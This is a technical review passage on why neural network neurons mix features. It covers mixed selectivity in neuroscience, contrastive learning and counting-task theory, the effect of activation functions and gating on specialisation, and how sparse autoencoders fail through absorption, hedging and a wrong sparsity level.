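Neuroscientists have a similar debate about real neurons. They say that a neuron that responds to a combination of variables has mixed selectivity, their usual name for polysemanticity (*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, 2022). The leading explanation, from Rigotti and colleagues (2013), is that non-linear mixtures let a simple linear readout compute many different functions of the variables. Dorrell and colleagues suggest that mixing may also save energy, which would be a reason to mix even if the brain never needs such functions.

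They use it to explain two recordings that seem to conflict. Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex of mammals, fire when an animal is at any of the locations that form a hexagonal lattice. Butler and colleagues (2019) found that rewards rotated the lattice but the cells still represented only position. Boccara and colleagues (2019) found that the lattice warped towards the rewards, so the cells mixed position with reward. Reward and position were correlated in both experiments. However, Butler and colleagues included periods with randomly placed rewards, so every combination of position and reward was possible. Boccara and colleagues kept the reward locations fixed for the day, which ruled out some combinations.

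In simulations, recurrent networks that tracked both position and reward kept them on separate neurons unless every simulated room had fixed rewards, in which case neurons mixed the two. The match with the recordings is encouraging, but the theory explains two results that were already known, and the experiments differed in more than the range of reward locations. A new experiment that changed only that range would be a stronger test.

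Dorrell and colleagues also show how a specialised neuron can look mixed. They simulated an animal that tracks three objects whose positions are correlated but range-independent, and each neuron represented one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would find that the neurons for the third responded to both of them, because all three positions are correlated.

The same problem arises in artificial networks, where nobody has a complete list of features. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) treats a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30 per cent most active neurons for more than one class of text. In the language model GPT-2, more than 60 per cent of the most active neurons for positive film reviews were also among the most active for negative ones, compared with 30 per cent expected by chance. A neuron that responds to film reviews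 in general would count as polysemantic by this measure, although it may represent only one feature.

### Telling the causes apart

Shi and colleagues point out that mixed responses alone do not show why a neuron mixes features. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether the trained network contains enough information to determine the reason, or whether one would need to know how it was trained.

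Training the same network several times from different random starting weights should help identify why neurons mix features. Chance collisions should combine different features in each run, whereas dependence between features should produce the same combinations, though on different neurons. Mixtures of mutually exclusive features would be harder to classify, because the data makes it possible for these features to share a neuron, but whether they do depends on the starting weights.

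Some evidence suggests that mixing in language models is not entirely accidental. *Signal in the Noise* used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features that interfere despite having unrelated meanings in two separately trained models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. Some of the same interference patterns appeared in both models, which would be surprising if random starting weights were the only cause. But the two models learned from broadly similar text, and a shortage of dimensions could also produce shared patterns if the data constrain how features overlap. The result therefore doesn't show that the kind of dependence Dorrell and colleagues describe causes the mixing.

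## How does the training task decide which features are separated?

The training task determines which combinations of features reduce the training error, so sparse features in the data are not enough to make neurons specialise. Neurons can learn single features when the network has to match two altered copies of an input. They learn the sum of the relevant patterns when the network has to classify inputs by how many of those patterns they contain. Many neurons specialise in one group of inputs when the network has to predict a number by a rule that differs between groups.

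### Matching two copies of an input

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. It makes two altered copies of each input and trains the network so that its outputs for the two copies are similar to each other and different from its outputs for other inputs. The alterations, called augmentations, are usually random crops and colour changes when the inputs are photographs.

Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, analysed this task on sparse data with a lot of noise. The data has D perpendicular features in d dimensions, where d is much larger than D. Each z_j is 0, +1 or −1, and about log log D features are active on average. The noise is Gaussian, with a variance of about √(log D)/D in every dimension. With 1,000 features, a million dimensions and constants set to one, about two features are active, with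 a combined length of 1.4, while the noise has a length of about 51. A neuron can still detect a feature because the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.05 along any one feature's direction.

The network is a single layer of mirror-image ReLU pairs, like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. Let s be the dot product between its outputs for the two copies, and s_1, s_2 and so on the dot products between its output for the first copy and its outputs for other inputs. The loss is

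−τ log[ e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + e^(s_1/τ) + e^(s_2/τ) + …) ],

where τ is a positive constant. The loss is low when s is much larger than the other dot products.

Without augmentation, the two copies are identical, including their noise. In the example, the noise contributes about 2,600 to the dot product of an input with itself, and the features about 2. The noise also distinguishes inputs better than the features do, because many inputs share a feature but no two have the same noise. During training, a neuron's components along noise directions grow about as fast as its components along features, and there are 999,000 noise directions but only 1,000 features.

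Wen and Li prove that such a network reaches a loss close to zero while learning almost nothing about the features. Its output for an input points in nearly the same direction as its output for that input's noise alone. A linear classifier trained on these outputs can't predict labels that depend on the features, however many labelled examples it gets.

### How masking separates features from noise

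Wen and Li's augmentation makes two copies of the input and assigns each coordinate to one of them at random, with equal probability. It sets that coordinate to zero in the other copy and doubles the values that remain. The noise in different coordinates is independent, so the noise in one copy contains no information about the noise in the other.

A feature survives masking because its direction is spread over many coordinates. Suppose M_j has a million entries of ±0.001, which gives it length one. Each copy keeps about half of these entries at double strength. The dot product of M_j with its own masked version is then about 500,000 × 2 × 0.000001 = 1, so both copies contain the feature at full strength. A feature confined to a single coordinate would appear in only one copy, and training would discard it along with the noise. Masking wouldn't remove noise that was strongly correlated across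 coordinates.

At first the thresholds are zero. A neuron's components along features all grow by the same percentage, while its components along noise barely grow, so the neuron moves into the space of the features without favouring any of them. Wen and Li then raise the thresholds by hand, and the race between features described earlier begins. They report that on artificial data the thresholds rise with augmentation and fall without it, but their proof does not cover trained thresholds.

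Contrastive training with D^1.01 neurons provably gives each neuron large weights on a bounded number of features, and gives every feature at least one neuron of its own. The combined length of a neuron's remaining weights becomes negligible as D grows. In Allen-Zhu and Li's classification task, by contrast, each feature's correlation with the label adds a dense mixture to every neuron. Contrastive training has no label, so it lacks this source of mixtures.

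A linear classifier needs only about D^1.001 labelled examples to predict labels from these outputs. Training on this task therefore separates the features without anyone having to specify in advance which will be useful.

Wen and Li's experiments on CIFAR-10 support the account of augmentation more directly than they support the account of single neurons. Without augmentation, a Wide-ResNet changed its weights but learned no recognisable features. Random crops helped, but the network still learned a dense mixture of colours. With colour distortion added, it learned clearer edges and shapes, and neurons in the second to fifth layers of AlexNet fired on fewer images. Neurons in networks trained on labels fired sparsely with or without this augmentation. Sparse firing is consistent with neurons that each learn one feature, but a neuron can fire rarely and still respond to several features.

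Augmentation can also remove useful features. Wen and Li found that networks trained on labels learned more colour features than networks trained contrastively. Torralba and Weiss (2026) note in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* that removing colour makes object recognition worse.

### Rare features

The theorem assumes that all features are equally common. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relax this assumption in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*. They study a network with one attention layer, which combines information from different parts of the input, followed by neurons like Wen and Li's. The two inputs in each pair have the same active features but independent noise, so no masking is needed.

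Early in training, a neuron's component along a feature grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency. Without weight decay, by the time the component along a common feature has grown 100-fold, the component along a feature half as common has grown only 10-fold. A neuron therefore needs a much larger initial lead to specialise in the rarer feature.

If the rarest of D features is half as frequent as the most common one, Liao and colleagues' upper limit on the number of large features per neuron rises from a constant to about D^0.75, or 178 for 1,000 features. Of m neurons, they can guarantee only about m/D⁴ for each feature alone, down from about m/D. With 1,000 features, guaranteeing one such neuron per feature would take about a trillion neurons. These are worst-case bounds, so they show how quickly the guarantee weakens but don't measure how many neurons actually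 mix features.

Liao and colleagues also prove that temporarily switching off the neurons with the smallest weights strengthens the learning of rare features. These neurons tend to carry the rare features, so switching them off increases the loss on inputs that contain those features, which gives these inputs more influence on the updates to the full network. On versions of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, this raised the accuracy of a linear classifier from 47 to 55 per cent and narrowed the accuracy gap between the most common and the rarest classes from 7.1 to 4.4 points. On CIFAR-10 with the same imbalance, accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent but the gap hardly changed. The image experiments did not measure whether more neurons specialised.

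### When the contrastive loss leaves the axes free

The rotation problem can also arise in contrastive learning, because a loss that depends only on dot products or distances between outputs does not change when a final layer rotates them all together. In Wen and Li's network, the thresholds come last, so no later layer can mix the features again.

Torralba and Weiss calculate the best solution for images whose statistics are the same at every position. They use crops that wrap around the image's edges, changes of brightness and contrast, and a blur that removes all detail finer than a set limit. A network can reach the lowest loss by measuring the image's power at several spatial frequencies and rescaling the measurements to equal variance. The calculation approximates the usual loss, and the approximation is exact for Gaussian outputs and very large batches.

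The filters for this solution are sinusoids, regular stripes across the whole filter, whereas sparse coding of photographs produces small local edges. Shifting the image doesn't change the power at each frequency, so the outputs for two crops match. The same solution works for both photographs and random noise, so it need not use any sparse structure in the photographs. Any rotation of the outputs works equally well.

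With added noise and arbitrary blurs, some frequencies become more useful than others, but the best filters are still sinusoids. Simple convolutional networks also learned sinusoidal filters in experiments. These networks averaged each filter's response over the whole image before comparing outputs, so the result may not hold for networks that retain each pattern's position. Still, it shows that augmentation can preserve sparse features without making each neuron learn a single feature.

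### Counting relevant patterns

Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, studied inputs that each contain some of D perpendicular patterns. These patterns correspond to features with a strength of 0 or 1. The label depends only on how many of the r relevant patterns are present. For example, it could be positive when more than half of them are present, or when an odd number are.

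The label in this task depends only on how many relevant patterns are present, so the network doesn't need to distinguish between them. Its neurons align with the sum of all the relevant patterns rather than with individual ones. Shi, Wei and Liang show that, for r relevant patterns, 3(r + 1) neurons are enough to compute any such label, and that all of these neurons can have input weights proportional to the sum. For five relevant patterns, that is 18 neurons, which differ only in their thresholds and output weights.

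For odd and even counts, separate neurons wouldn't work in a network with one hidden layer. Suppose there are two relevant patterns, and the output should be high when exactly one is present. If each pattern has its own neuron, each neuron has to raise the output when its pattern appears alone. When both patterns appear, the output is then even higher, although it should be low. Neurons that respond to the count, n, can solve the problem with

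ReLU(n) − 2 ReLU(n − 1),

which equals 0, 1 and 0 for counts of 0, 1 and 2.

Training reaches the sum within two gradient steps. In the first step, a neuron's weight along each pattern changes in proportion to the pattern's correlation with the label, counting only the inputs on which the neuron fires. With random starting weights, any single pattern hardly affects whether the neuron fires, so this correlation is close to zero for every background pattern and, by assumption, about the same for every relevant pattern. The second step further reduces the background weights relative to the relevant ones.

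The first step also uses enough weight decay to erase the starting weights, so no neuron can keep an initial lead for one pattern the way the lucky neurons do in Allen-Zhu and Li's network. The label in Allen-Zhu and Li's task also depends on a weighted sum, but many neurons there separate the features, which lets thresholds filter the noise out of each one. The counting task has no noise in its inputs. Knowing whether a label depends on a sum is therefore not enough to predict what neurons learn, because noise, thresholds and starting weights also matter.

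One simulation used 100 patterns in 500 dimensions. Five of the patterns were relevant, and the label depended on whether an odd number of them was present. After two training steps, the neurons' weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the sum of the relevant patterns or its negative. A classifier trained on the neurons' outputs reached about 52 per cent accuracy after the first step and about 100 per cent after the second. Each background pattern was present in half of the inputs, so these data were far from sparse. The theorem also covers rarer background patterns, down to a probability of about r²/D.

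### Why learning the sum is still an advantage

Learning the sum gives the network a large advantage over methods whose features are fixed before they see the data. Shi, Wei and Liang compare it with linear models that use N fixed features and have weights of total length at most B. If r is odd, at least 5 and at most D/16, some task of this kind forces every such model to have a loss of at least

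p(1 − √(2N) B / 2^r),

where p is the probability of each background pattern. With 25 relevant patterns and B = 100, this bound stays above zero until N reaches about 56 billion. Fixed features would have to cover the exponentially many possible sets of relevant patterns, while gradient descent uses the data to find the right one.

The number of neurons a trained network needs grows only as a power of r, but the power in the proof is 12. Ignoring constants, that means about 244 million neurons for five patterns, whereas the simulated network had a few hundred. The theorem proves the advantage for large r, and the simulation suggests that it also holds for much smaller r.

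The network also relies on correlations between single patterns and the label. Suppose instead that each pattern is present independently in half of the inputs, and the label depends on whether the number of relevant patterns present is odd. Then no single pattern correlates with the label, and the first gradient step contains no useful signal. Shi, Wei and Liang prove that a broad class of algorithms, including the usual forms of gradient descent, cannot learn this task in a reasonable time. In the simulation, the network and two fixed-feature methods all did about as well as chance.

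The weights of a 50-neuron network gathered into two clusters during training on images of handwritten zeros and ones. Similar clusters formed on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. This clustering matches the theory's prediction that many neurons learn the same direction, but it does not show that the direction is a sum of several patterns.

### Classes and activation functions

Even with the same labels, the activation function can change which classes each neuron responds to. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, trained networks to sort perpendicular inputs into three randomly assigned classes. With linear neurons, every neuron responded to all the classes, at different strengths. With sigmoid neurons, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, large groups of neurons responded to the same combination of classes.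 With ReLUs, three very active neurons each responded to one class, and the others carried almost no information about the classes.

The overall similarities between the network's responses to different inputs were much the same in all three cases, so measuring them would not reveal the difference. For sigmoid neurons, the combinations also depended on the numerical targets. When the target was 1 for the correct class and 0.1 for the others, some neurons responded to one class and some to two. When the target for the other classes was 0.5, no neuron responded to only one class.

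The three ReLU neurons are selective for classes but not for anything simpler in the inputs. Each has to respond to many perpendicular inputs that share only a label, so its weights must combine their directions. The results also depend on regularising the output weights more strongly for larger datasets, which is uncommon in practice.

### A different rule for each cluster

In regression, the correct answer is a number, and the features that determine it can vary between inputs. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues studied such a task in *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (August 2026). Each input has 60 coordinates and belongs to one of 25 clusters. The first 25 coordinates identify the cluster. In cluster 3, for example, coordinate 3 is close to 1 and the other 24 are close to 0. The next 25 coordinates are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and only one of them affects the answer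 in each cluster. In cluster 3, the answer depends on coordinate 28 through a fixed function, such as a sine or a cubic. The last ten coordinates don't affect the answer in any cluster.

A neuron that mixed coordinates 28 and 29 would pick up irrelevant variation in both of the clusters it responded to. The task therefore favours neurons that combine a cluster's identity with the one coordinate that matters in that cluster. Abedsoltan and colleagues call a neuron specialised if its weights have a cosine of at least 0.9 with the plane spanned by these two directions. A neuron with equal weight on both directions would count as a mixture of two features by the definition used so far, and this task requires that mixture.

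Clusters also differ from sparse features in that each input belongs to exactly one cluster, whereas several sparse features can be active at once and add together. The coordinates that determine the answers are not sparse either, since they vary in every input, including inputs whose answers they don't affect. This experiment tests whether neurons can separate local rules, not whether they can recover a sparse dictionary.

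The networks had 4,096 hidden neurons and 500,000 training examples. Abedsoltan and colleagues calculated each neuron's importance from the size of its input and output weights, and treated the smallest set of neurons that made up 99.9 per cent of the total importance as active. A specialised neuron fires mainly for its own cluster if more than half of its total squared activation comes from that cluster. GELU is a smooth version of the ReLU, while ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated units that multiply two signals.

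| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised, share of active | Mainly own cluster, share of specialised | Mainly own cluster, share of active | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 65.7% | 10% | 0.054 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 45.7% | 36% | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 95.6% | 42% | 0.012 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 71.8% | 41% | 0.005 |

The ReLU network had the lowest share of specialised neurons but the largest number, about 610 compared with 335 for GELU, because it had more active neurons. Chance can't explain the specialisation, because almost none passed the test when the researchers randomised the neurons' weight directions.

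Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified version of the task, neurons specialise. This version has ReLUs, unlimited data, very small starting weights and the same cubic rule in every cluster. Early in training, every neuron turns towards one cluster's plane, and its starting direction determines which. About 196 neurons are enough to cover all 25 clusters with 99 per cent probability. The theorem covers only early training, and the experiments used four kinds of curve rather than one, which may be why far fewer ReLU neurons specialised in the experiments.

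### How gating can help

A specialised neuron can still fire for many other clusters, because an ordinary neuron adds its two inputs before applying the threshold. Suppose a neuron has equal weights of 0.71 on coordinates 3 and 28 and a threshold of 0.71. It fires on half of the inputs from cluster 3. But coordinate 28 varies just as much in the other clusters, and its value is high enough to make the neuron fire on about 16 per cent of their inputs. With 24 other clusters, only about 21 per cent of the neuron's squared activation comes from cluster 3, even though its weights lie exactly in the right plane.

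Putting more weight on the cluster's identity makes the neuron more selective for cluster 3, but less responsive to the coordinate that determines the answer. With a weight of 0.95 on the identity, 0.31 on the coordinate and a threshold of 0.6, about 89 per cent of the squared activation comes from cluster 3.

A ReGLU unit avoids this trade-off. It computes

ReLU(w_g·x + b_g) × (w_v·x + b_v),

so one set of weights can identify the cluster while the other reads the relevant coordinate. If the first factor is ReLU(x_3 − 0.5) and the second is x_28, the unit outputs about 0.5 x_28 in cluster 3 and almost always zero elsewhere. Language models often use gated units of this kind, which a later section discusses.

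SwiGLU replaces the ReLU with a smooth function that is slightly negative for negative inputs, so its gate doesn't close completely. With the same weights as in the ReGLU example, the gate would be about 0.31 in cluster 3 and −0.19 in every other cluster, and only about 10 per cent of the squared activation would come from cluster 3. Multiplying the gate's weights and bias by ten would raise this to over 99 per cent. This leak may be why fewer specialised neurons fire mainly for their own cluster with SwiGLU than with ReGLU. GELU has a similar leak.

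A second experiment, with 50 clusters in 40 dimensions and overlapping directions, fits this explanation better than the first. Of the specialised neurons, 99.5 per cent fired mainly for their own cluster with ReLU and 99.2 per cent with ReGLU, compared with 65.4 per cent with GELU and 68.9 per cent with SwiGLU. The ReLU result shows that neurons can be selective without gating. ReLU's figure was 65.7 per cent in the first experiment, so neither experiment gives a general ranking of activation functions.

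A network that separates the clusters needs less data. Abedsoltan and colleagues compared their networks with a kernel method that learns one set of important directions for all inputs. The two performed about equally well with one or two clusters, but the networks did clearly better with 50. In a related setting with K clusters, they prove that on the order of K⁷ examples are enough for the best network of limited weight size, while the kernel method needs more examples than any fixed power of K. They do not prove that gradient descent finds this network. In the first experiment, SwiGLU's specialised neurons were less selective than ReGLU's, but its test error was less than half as high.

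## Can a sparse autoencoder recover the features that neurons mix?

A layer's activations can contain separate features even if every neuron responds to several. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores three features in the triangle described earlier, with the first feature along neuron 1's axis. Neuron 1 then responds to all three features. But if we add three new ReLU units, each with its weights along one feature's direction, only the matching unit responds when a single feature is active. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns units of this kind from the layer's activations.

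Researchers first record the activations of one layer on a large amount of text. Each recorded vector x takes the place of the input in the sparse coding model, so the feature directions M_j are now directions in the layer's activations. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes an activation for each unit i,

a_i = ReLU(w_i·x − b_i),

from the unit's weights w_i and threshold b_i. The second half, the decoder, gives each unit a direction v_i and rebuilds x as a_1v_1 + … + a_mv_m plus a constant vector. Training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt vector. If it succeeds, the v_i are the dictionary and the a_i are the strengths of the features.

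An SAE usually has many more units than the layer has dimensions, so it could rebuild x perfectly without separating any features. Training therefore also has to keep most units at zero. One method adds an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the activations, but this makes the activations smaller than the features' true strengths. For one feature with a true strength of 1, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, and with λ = 0.2 the best activation is 0.9. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this effect in a small network with known features. Re-optimising the activations of the units that an L1 SAE had selected raised those activations by 22.5 per cent on average.

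A TopK SAE keeps the K largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. In Bal's test, re-optimising left its average activation unchanged. However, someone has to choose K, and units that never rank among the top K receive no gradient and can stay inactive permanently.

### A training method with a guarantee

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a form of SAE training finds every feature under certain conditions. They write the data as X = HV, where each row of X is an activation vector, the corresponding row of H contains its feature strengths, and the rows of V are the feature directions. This is x = Mz without noise, written for all the data at once. Strengths cannot be negative, and D can be larger than d.

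Their algorithm controls sparsity by adjusting each unit's threshold. Gradient descent trains the weights, and every 50 steps the algorithm checks how often each unit has fired. It raises the threshold of any unit that fires more often than its target and lowers the threshold of any unit that almost never fires. The practical version divides the units into ten groups, with targets from 10 per cent of inputs down to 0.1 per cent, to suit both common and rare features.

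The theorem covers a simpler version, in which every unit has the same fixed threshold. The decoder's output is also scaled down to nearly zero, so the units do not affect one another. The feature directions are random Gaussian vectors, and the number of active features k stays constant as D grows. The table gives the main conditions for three equally strong active features, ignoring constants and small corrections. Here p is the share of inputs on which a unit fires.

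| Condition | General form | With D = 65,536 and d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a feature's inputs that also contain any one other feature | well below 1/√D | well below 0.4% |
| Firing frequency p | between 1/D and the smaller of d/D and D^(−2/3) | 0.0015% to 0.06% |
| Number of units | at least D(1/p)³ | about 280 trillion |

The rarest feature also cannot be much rarer than the most common one. If all the conditions hold, after a number of steps that does not grow with D, every feature will with high probability have at least one unit whose alignment with it approaches 1 as D grows.

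The number of units is enormous because their starting weights are random. With random feature directions, the interference at a unit is roughly Gaussian, and thresholds and overlaps here are measured in its standard deviations. A unit that fires on a fraction p = 0.06 per cent of inputs has a threshold b of about 3.8, by the approximation p ≈ e^(−b²/2). When three features share an input equally, each has a strength of 1/√3, or about 0.58. To fire for its feature, a unit therefore needs a starting overlap equal to the threshold divided by this strength, or about 6.7 standard deviations. By the same approximation, only about one random unit in four billion overlaps that much with a given feature, and there are 65,536 features to cover.

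The proof follows one such unit, which resembles the lucky neurons in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem. At first it fires up to 13 times as often as its feature occurs, so most of its firings are false. But the inputs that contain its feature all push the weights the same way, while the others push in many different directions and largely cancel. If f is the share of inputs that contain the feature, then ignoring constants, logarithms and the remaining noise, one step changes the alignment α according to

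1/α_new = 1 + (p/(fd)) × 1/α_old.

In the example, f is 3/65,536 and p/(fd) is about 0.013. The unit's alignment starts at about 0.21 and reaches 0.94 after one step and 0.99 after two. The neglected factors would slow this down. The formula also explains the upper limit of d/D on the firing frequency, because the error shrinks only if p is well below fd.

After the first step, the weights depend on the feature directions, so the interference might no longer be Gaussian. Chen and colleagues show that after t steps the weights depend on the directions only through a few weighted sums. Everything else about the directions is still random, so the interference stays close to Gaussian for the few steps that the proof needs.

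Simulations needed far fewer units than the theorem requires. With 65,536 features and about 262,000 units, the SAE recovered features at roughly the firing frequencies that the theorem allows. These units did affect one another, because once one unit has learned a feature, that feature disappears from the reconstruction error and other units no longer move towards it. The limit on co-occurrence, however, matched the simulations closely. With 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as the share of inputs that two features had in common approached 1/√256, or about 6 per cent.

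### Tests on a language model

Chen and colleagues also trained SAEs with 66,000 units on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used outputs from three of its layers as it processed computer code, and from one of those layers as it processed Wikipedia text. With the same share of units active, their grouped method rebuilt the activations about as accurately as TopK and more accurately than the L1 penalty. It also needed less tuning, because increasing the number of groups beyond about ten changed its results little.

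The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chen and colleagues tested whether separate training runs found the same directions. They trained three SAEs from different random starts and looked for units with a close match in every other run. Their method was more consistent than TopK, but SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more consistent than both in three of four comparisons. The comparisons covered only the top 200 or so, or the top 33, of the 66,000 units, ranked by how strongly or how distinctively they activated.

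Consistency between training runs is weak evidence that they recovered the true features. If a wrong dictionary has a lower training loss than the true one, every run may find the same wrong dictionary. Real features also violate the theorem's conditions. For example, the feature "starts with S" occurs 100 per cent of the time that the feature for the word "short" does, while the theorem's limit on co-occurrence is well below 1 per cent.

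### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies such pairs. In its simplest example, feature 1 is present in 25 per cent of inputs and feature 2 in 5 per cent, always together with feature 1. An SAE can reduce the number of active units in the same way as the "animal" and "dog" neurons described earlier. It gives unit 2 the decoder direction M_1 + M_2 and keeps unit 1 inactive whenever feature 2 is present. This lowers the average number of active units from 0.30 to 0.25, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

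Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four units on four features and confirmed that training finds this solution. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a general one, the unit for the general feature stopped firing when the specific feature was present. They call this absorption, because the unit for the specific feature has absorbed part of the general feature.

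Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. One unit fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A second unit fires on forms of the word "short". Its component along the "starts with S" direction is about a fifth of the first unit's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". When they switched off the second unit, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". After they removed the "starts with S" component from the unit, switching it off had no significant effect.

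Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the general unit does not activate at all and one other unit clearly takes its place.

An SAE with absorption retains the general feature, because the decoder still adds its direction whenever the feature is present. But an inactive unit doesn't show that its feature is absent. If someone uses a unit to detect deceptive behaviour, for example, the cases it misses could be the ones that matter most. Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption might also be useful. It makes a unit's encoder weights differ from its decoder direction in a characteristic way, which could help researchers find hierarchies among features.

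### Hedging

Making the SAE narrower reduces absorption but causes another kind of mixing. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single unit on the same kind of pair, where feature 2 is present in a fifth of the inputs that contain feature 1. The unit learned mainly feature 1 with some of feature 2 mixed in, even though it could have represented feature 1 alone.

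This happens because a mixed direction can give a lower squared error. Suppose the unit fires with an activation of 1 whenever feature 1 is present. With the decoder direction M_1, the error is 1 on the 5 per cent of inputs that also contain feature 2 and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.05. With the direction M_1 + 0.2M_2, the error is 0.04 on the inputs that contain only feature 1, which are 20 per cent of the total, and 0.64 on the 5 per cent that contain both. The average is 0.008 + 0.032 = 0.04, which is lower. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because adding some of feature 2 to the decoder direction doesn't make the unit fire on more inputs.

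Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. If features 1 and 2 occur together less often than chance, the unit that learns feature 1 also learns a negative amount of feature 2. If they are independent, the unit learns feature 1 correctly, and the decoder's constant vector captures the average of feature 2. Giving the SAE a second unit solves the problem when the features are only correlated, but it replaces hedging with absorption when one feature implies the other.

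To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 units to a trained SAE and continued training. They compared the result with a copy trained for equally long without the new units. If the old units had been hedging, they should lose some of their components along the new units' directions. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with between 128 and 65,536 units, the old units always lost more along these directions than along random ones. The loss was much smaller in wide SAEs but never reached zero. One new unit fired on stylesheets in web pages, and the old unit that lost the most along its direction was one for an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets.

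An SAE for a language model is probably too narrow for some features, which causes hedging, but wide enough that other features absorb parts of each other. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first few units to rebuild the activations on their own. These units then act as a very narrow SAE, so they hedge more. In an encoder, hedging adds specific features to a general unit and absorption subtracts them, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two effects. In a test with four artificial features, the right weighting of the narrow part's loss gave an almost perfect SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, a moderate weighting improved most of their measures, but they don't expect a single weighting to suit all features.

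### The wrong number of active units

An SAE with enough units can still mix features if too few of them can be active at a time. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built data with five perpendicular features, each present in 40 per cent of inputs, so that two were active on average. Feature 1 tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of 2 active units learned all five features exactly. With an average of 1.8, the units for the other four features each also learned some of feature 1, even though training had started from the correct solution.

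The cause is similar to that of hedging. When an input contains two features but only one unit is allowed to fire, that unit can reduce the error by also representing some of the missing feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that if the SAE has fewer active units than the data have active features, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error. Gradient descent can therefore move away from the correct solution.

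A larger test used 50 features, 11 of them active on average, and limited the SAE to 5 active units. The trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active units, and the true dictionary would look worse than an incorrect one on such a plot.

Allowing 18 active units also caused mixing, but many units still learned correct features, whereas allowing only 5 caused mixing in every unit. An SAE that started with too many active units learned the right features when the number was gradually lowered to 11, but one that started with too few remained partly wrong after the number was raised to 11.

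The number of active features in a language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the sparsity level at which the decoder directions overlap least, because units that mix the same features have more similar directions. This gave the correct level on the artificial data. On Gemma-2-2B, it gave a level at which SAE units were also most useful for detecting known concepts. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active units. If they are right, some SAE failures result from a poorly chosen sparsity level rather than from the method itself.

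Low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has found the features. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four leading types of SAE on artificial data with known features. Three of them explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

### The right direction on a silent unit

When the true features are known, researchers usually count one as recovered if some decoder direction has a high cosine with it. But this does not test the encoder, which determines when a unit fires. Bal's audit, from July 2026, checked both. A small network compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them. An SAE with 128 units, 4 active at a time, had a decoder direction with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 for each of the 22. Bal then presented each feature alone. Two of the 22 matching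 units never fired, although their cosines were above 0.999.

Both cases involved opposite pairs, which networks often form when they are short of dimensions. Features 1 and 8, for example, pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, and the same unit was the closest match for both. It fired whenever feature 1 was present but never for feature 8, because its ReLU blocks negative inputs. Switching the unit off therefore had no effect on feature 8. Forcing its activation to a negative value, which it never takes by itself, increased feature 8 in the network's output about 310 times as much as it changed the other features on average. The unit's direction can therefore steer the network towards feature 8, even though the unit cannot detect that feature.

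These two matches are partly an effect of the usual matching rule, since a rule that required a positive cosine would have rejected them. Bal's headline figure, that up to 77 per cent of recovered features have no causal effect, is less convincing. It represents 17 of 22 closest matches, most of which had cosines below 0.90, in an SAE with a deliberately poor setting of 13 active units. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control over randomness, 18 features met the threshold, and 3 of the units matched to them never fired.

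Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts and directions estimated from a few prompts for each. Only 7 concepts met a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of the 7 matching units never fired. These numbers are too small to estimate how common the problem is in real SAEs. The check takes little compute, though, because it only requires running the encoder on inputs that contain the feature.

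### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often rate the units of a language model's SAE by how well people or other models can describe them. In one test, a language model writes a description of a unit from the text that activates it most. A model then uses only this description to judge which highlighted words really activate the unit. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* to SAEs for Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to SAEs for copies of these models with random weights.

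In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Common reconstruction measures were also similar in many cases. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every word, and the scores fell almost to chance.

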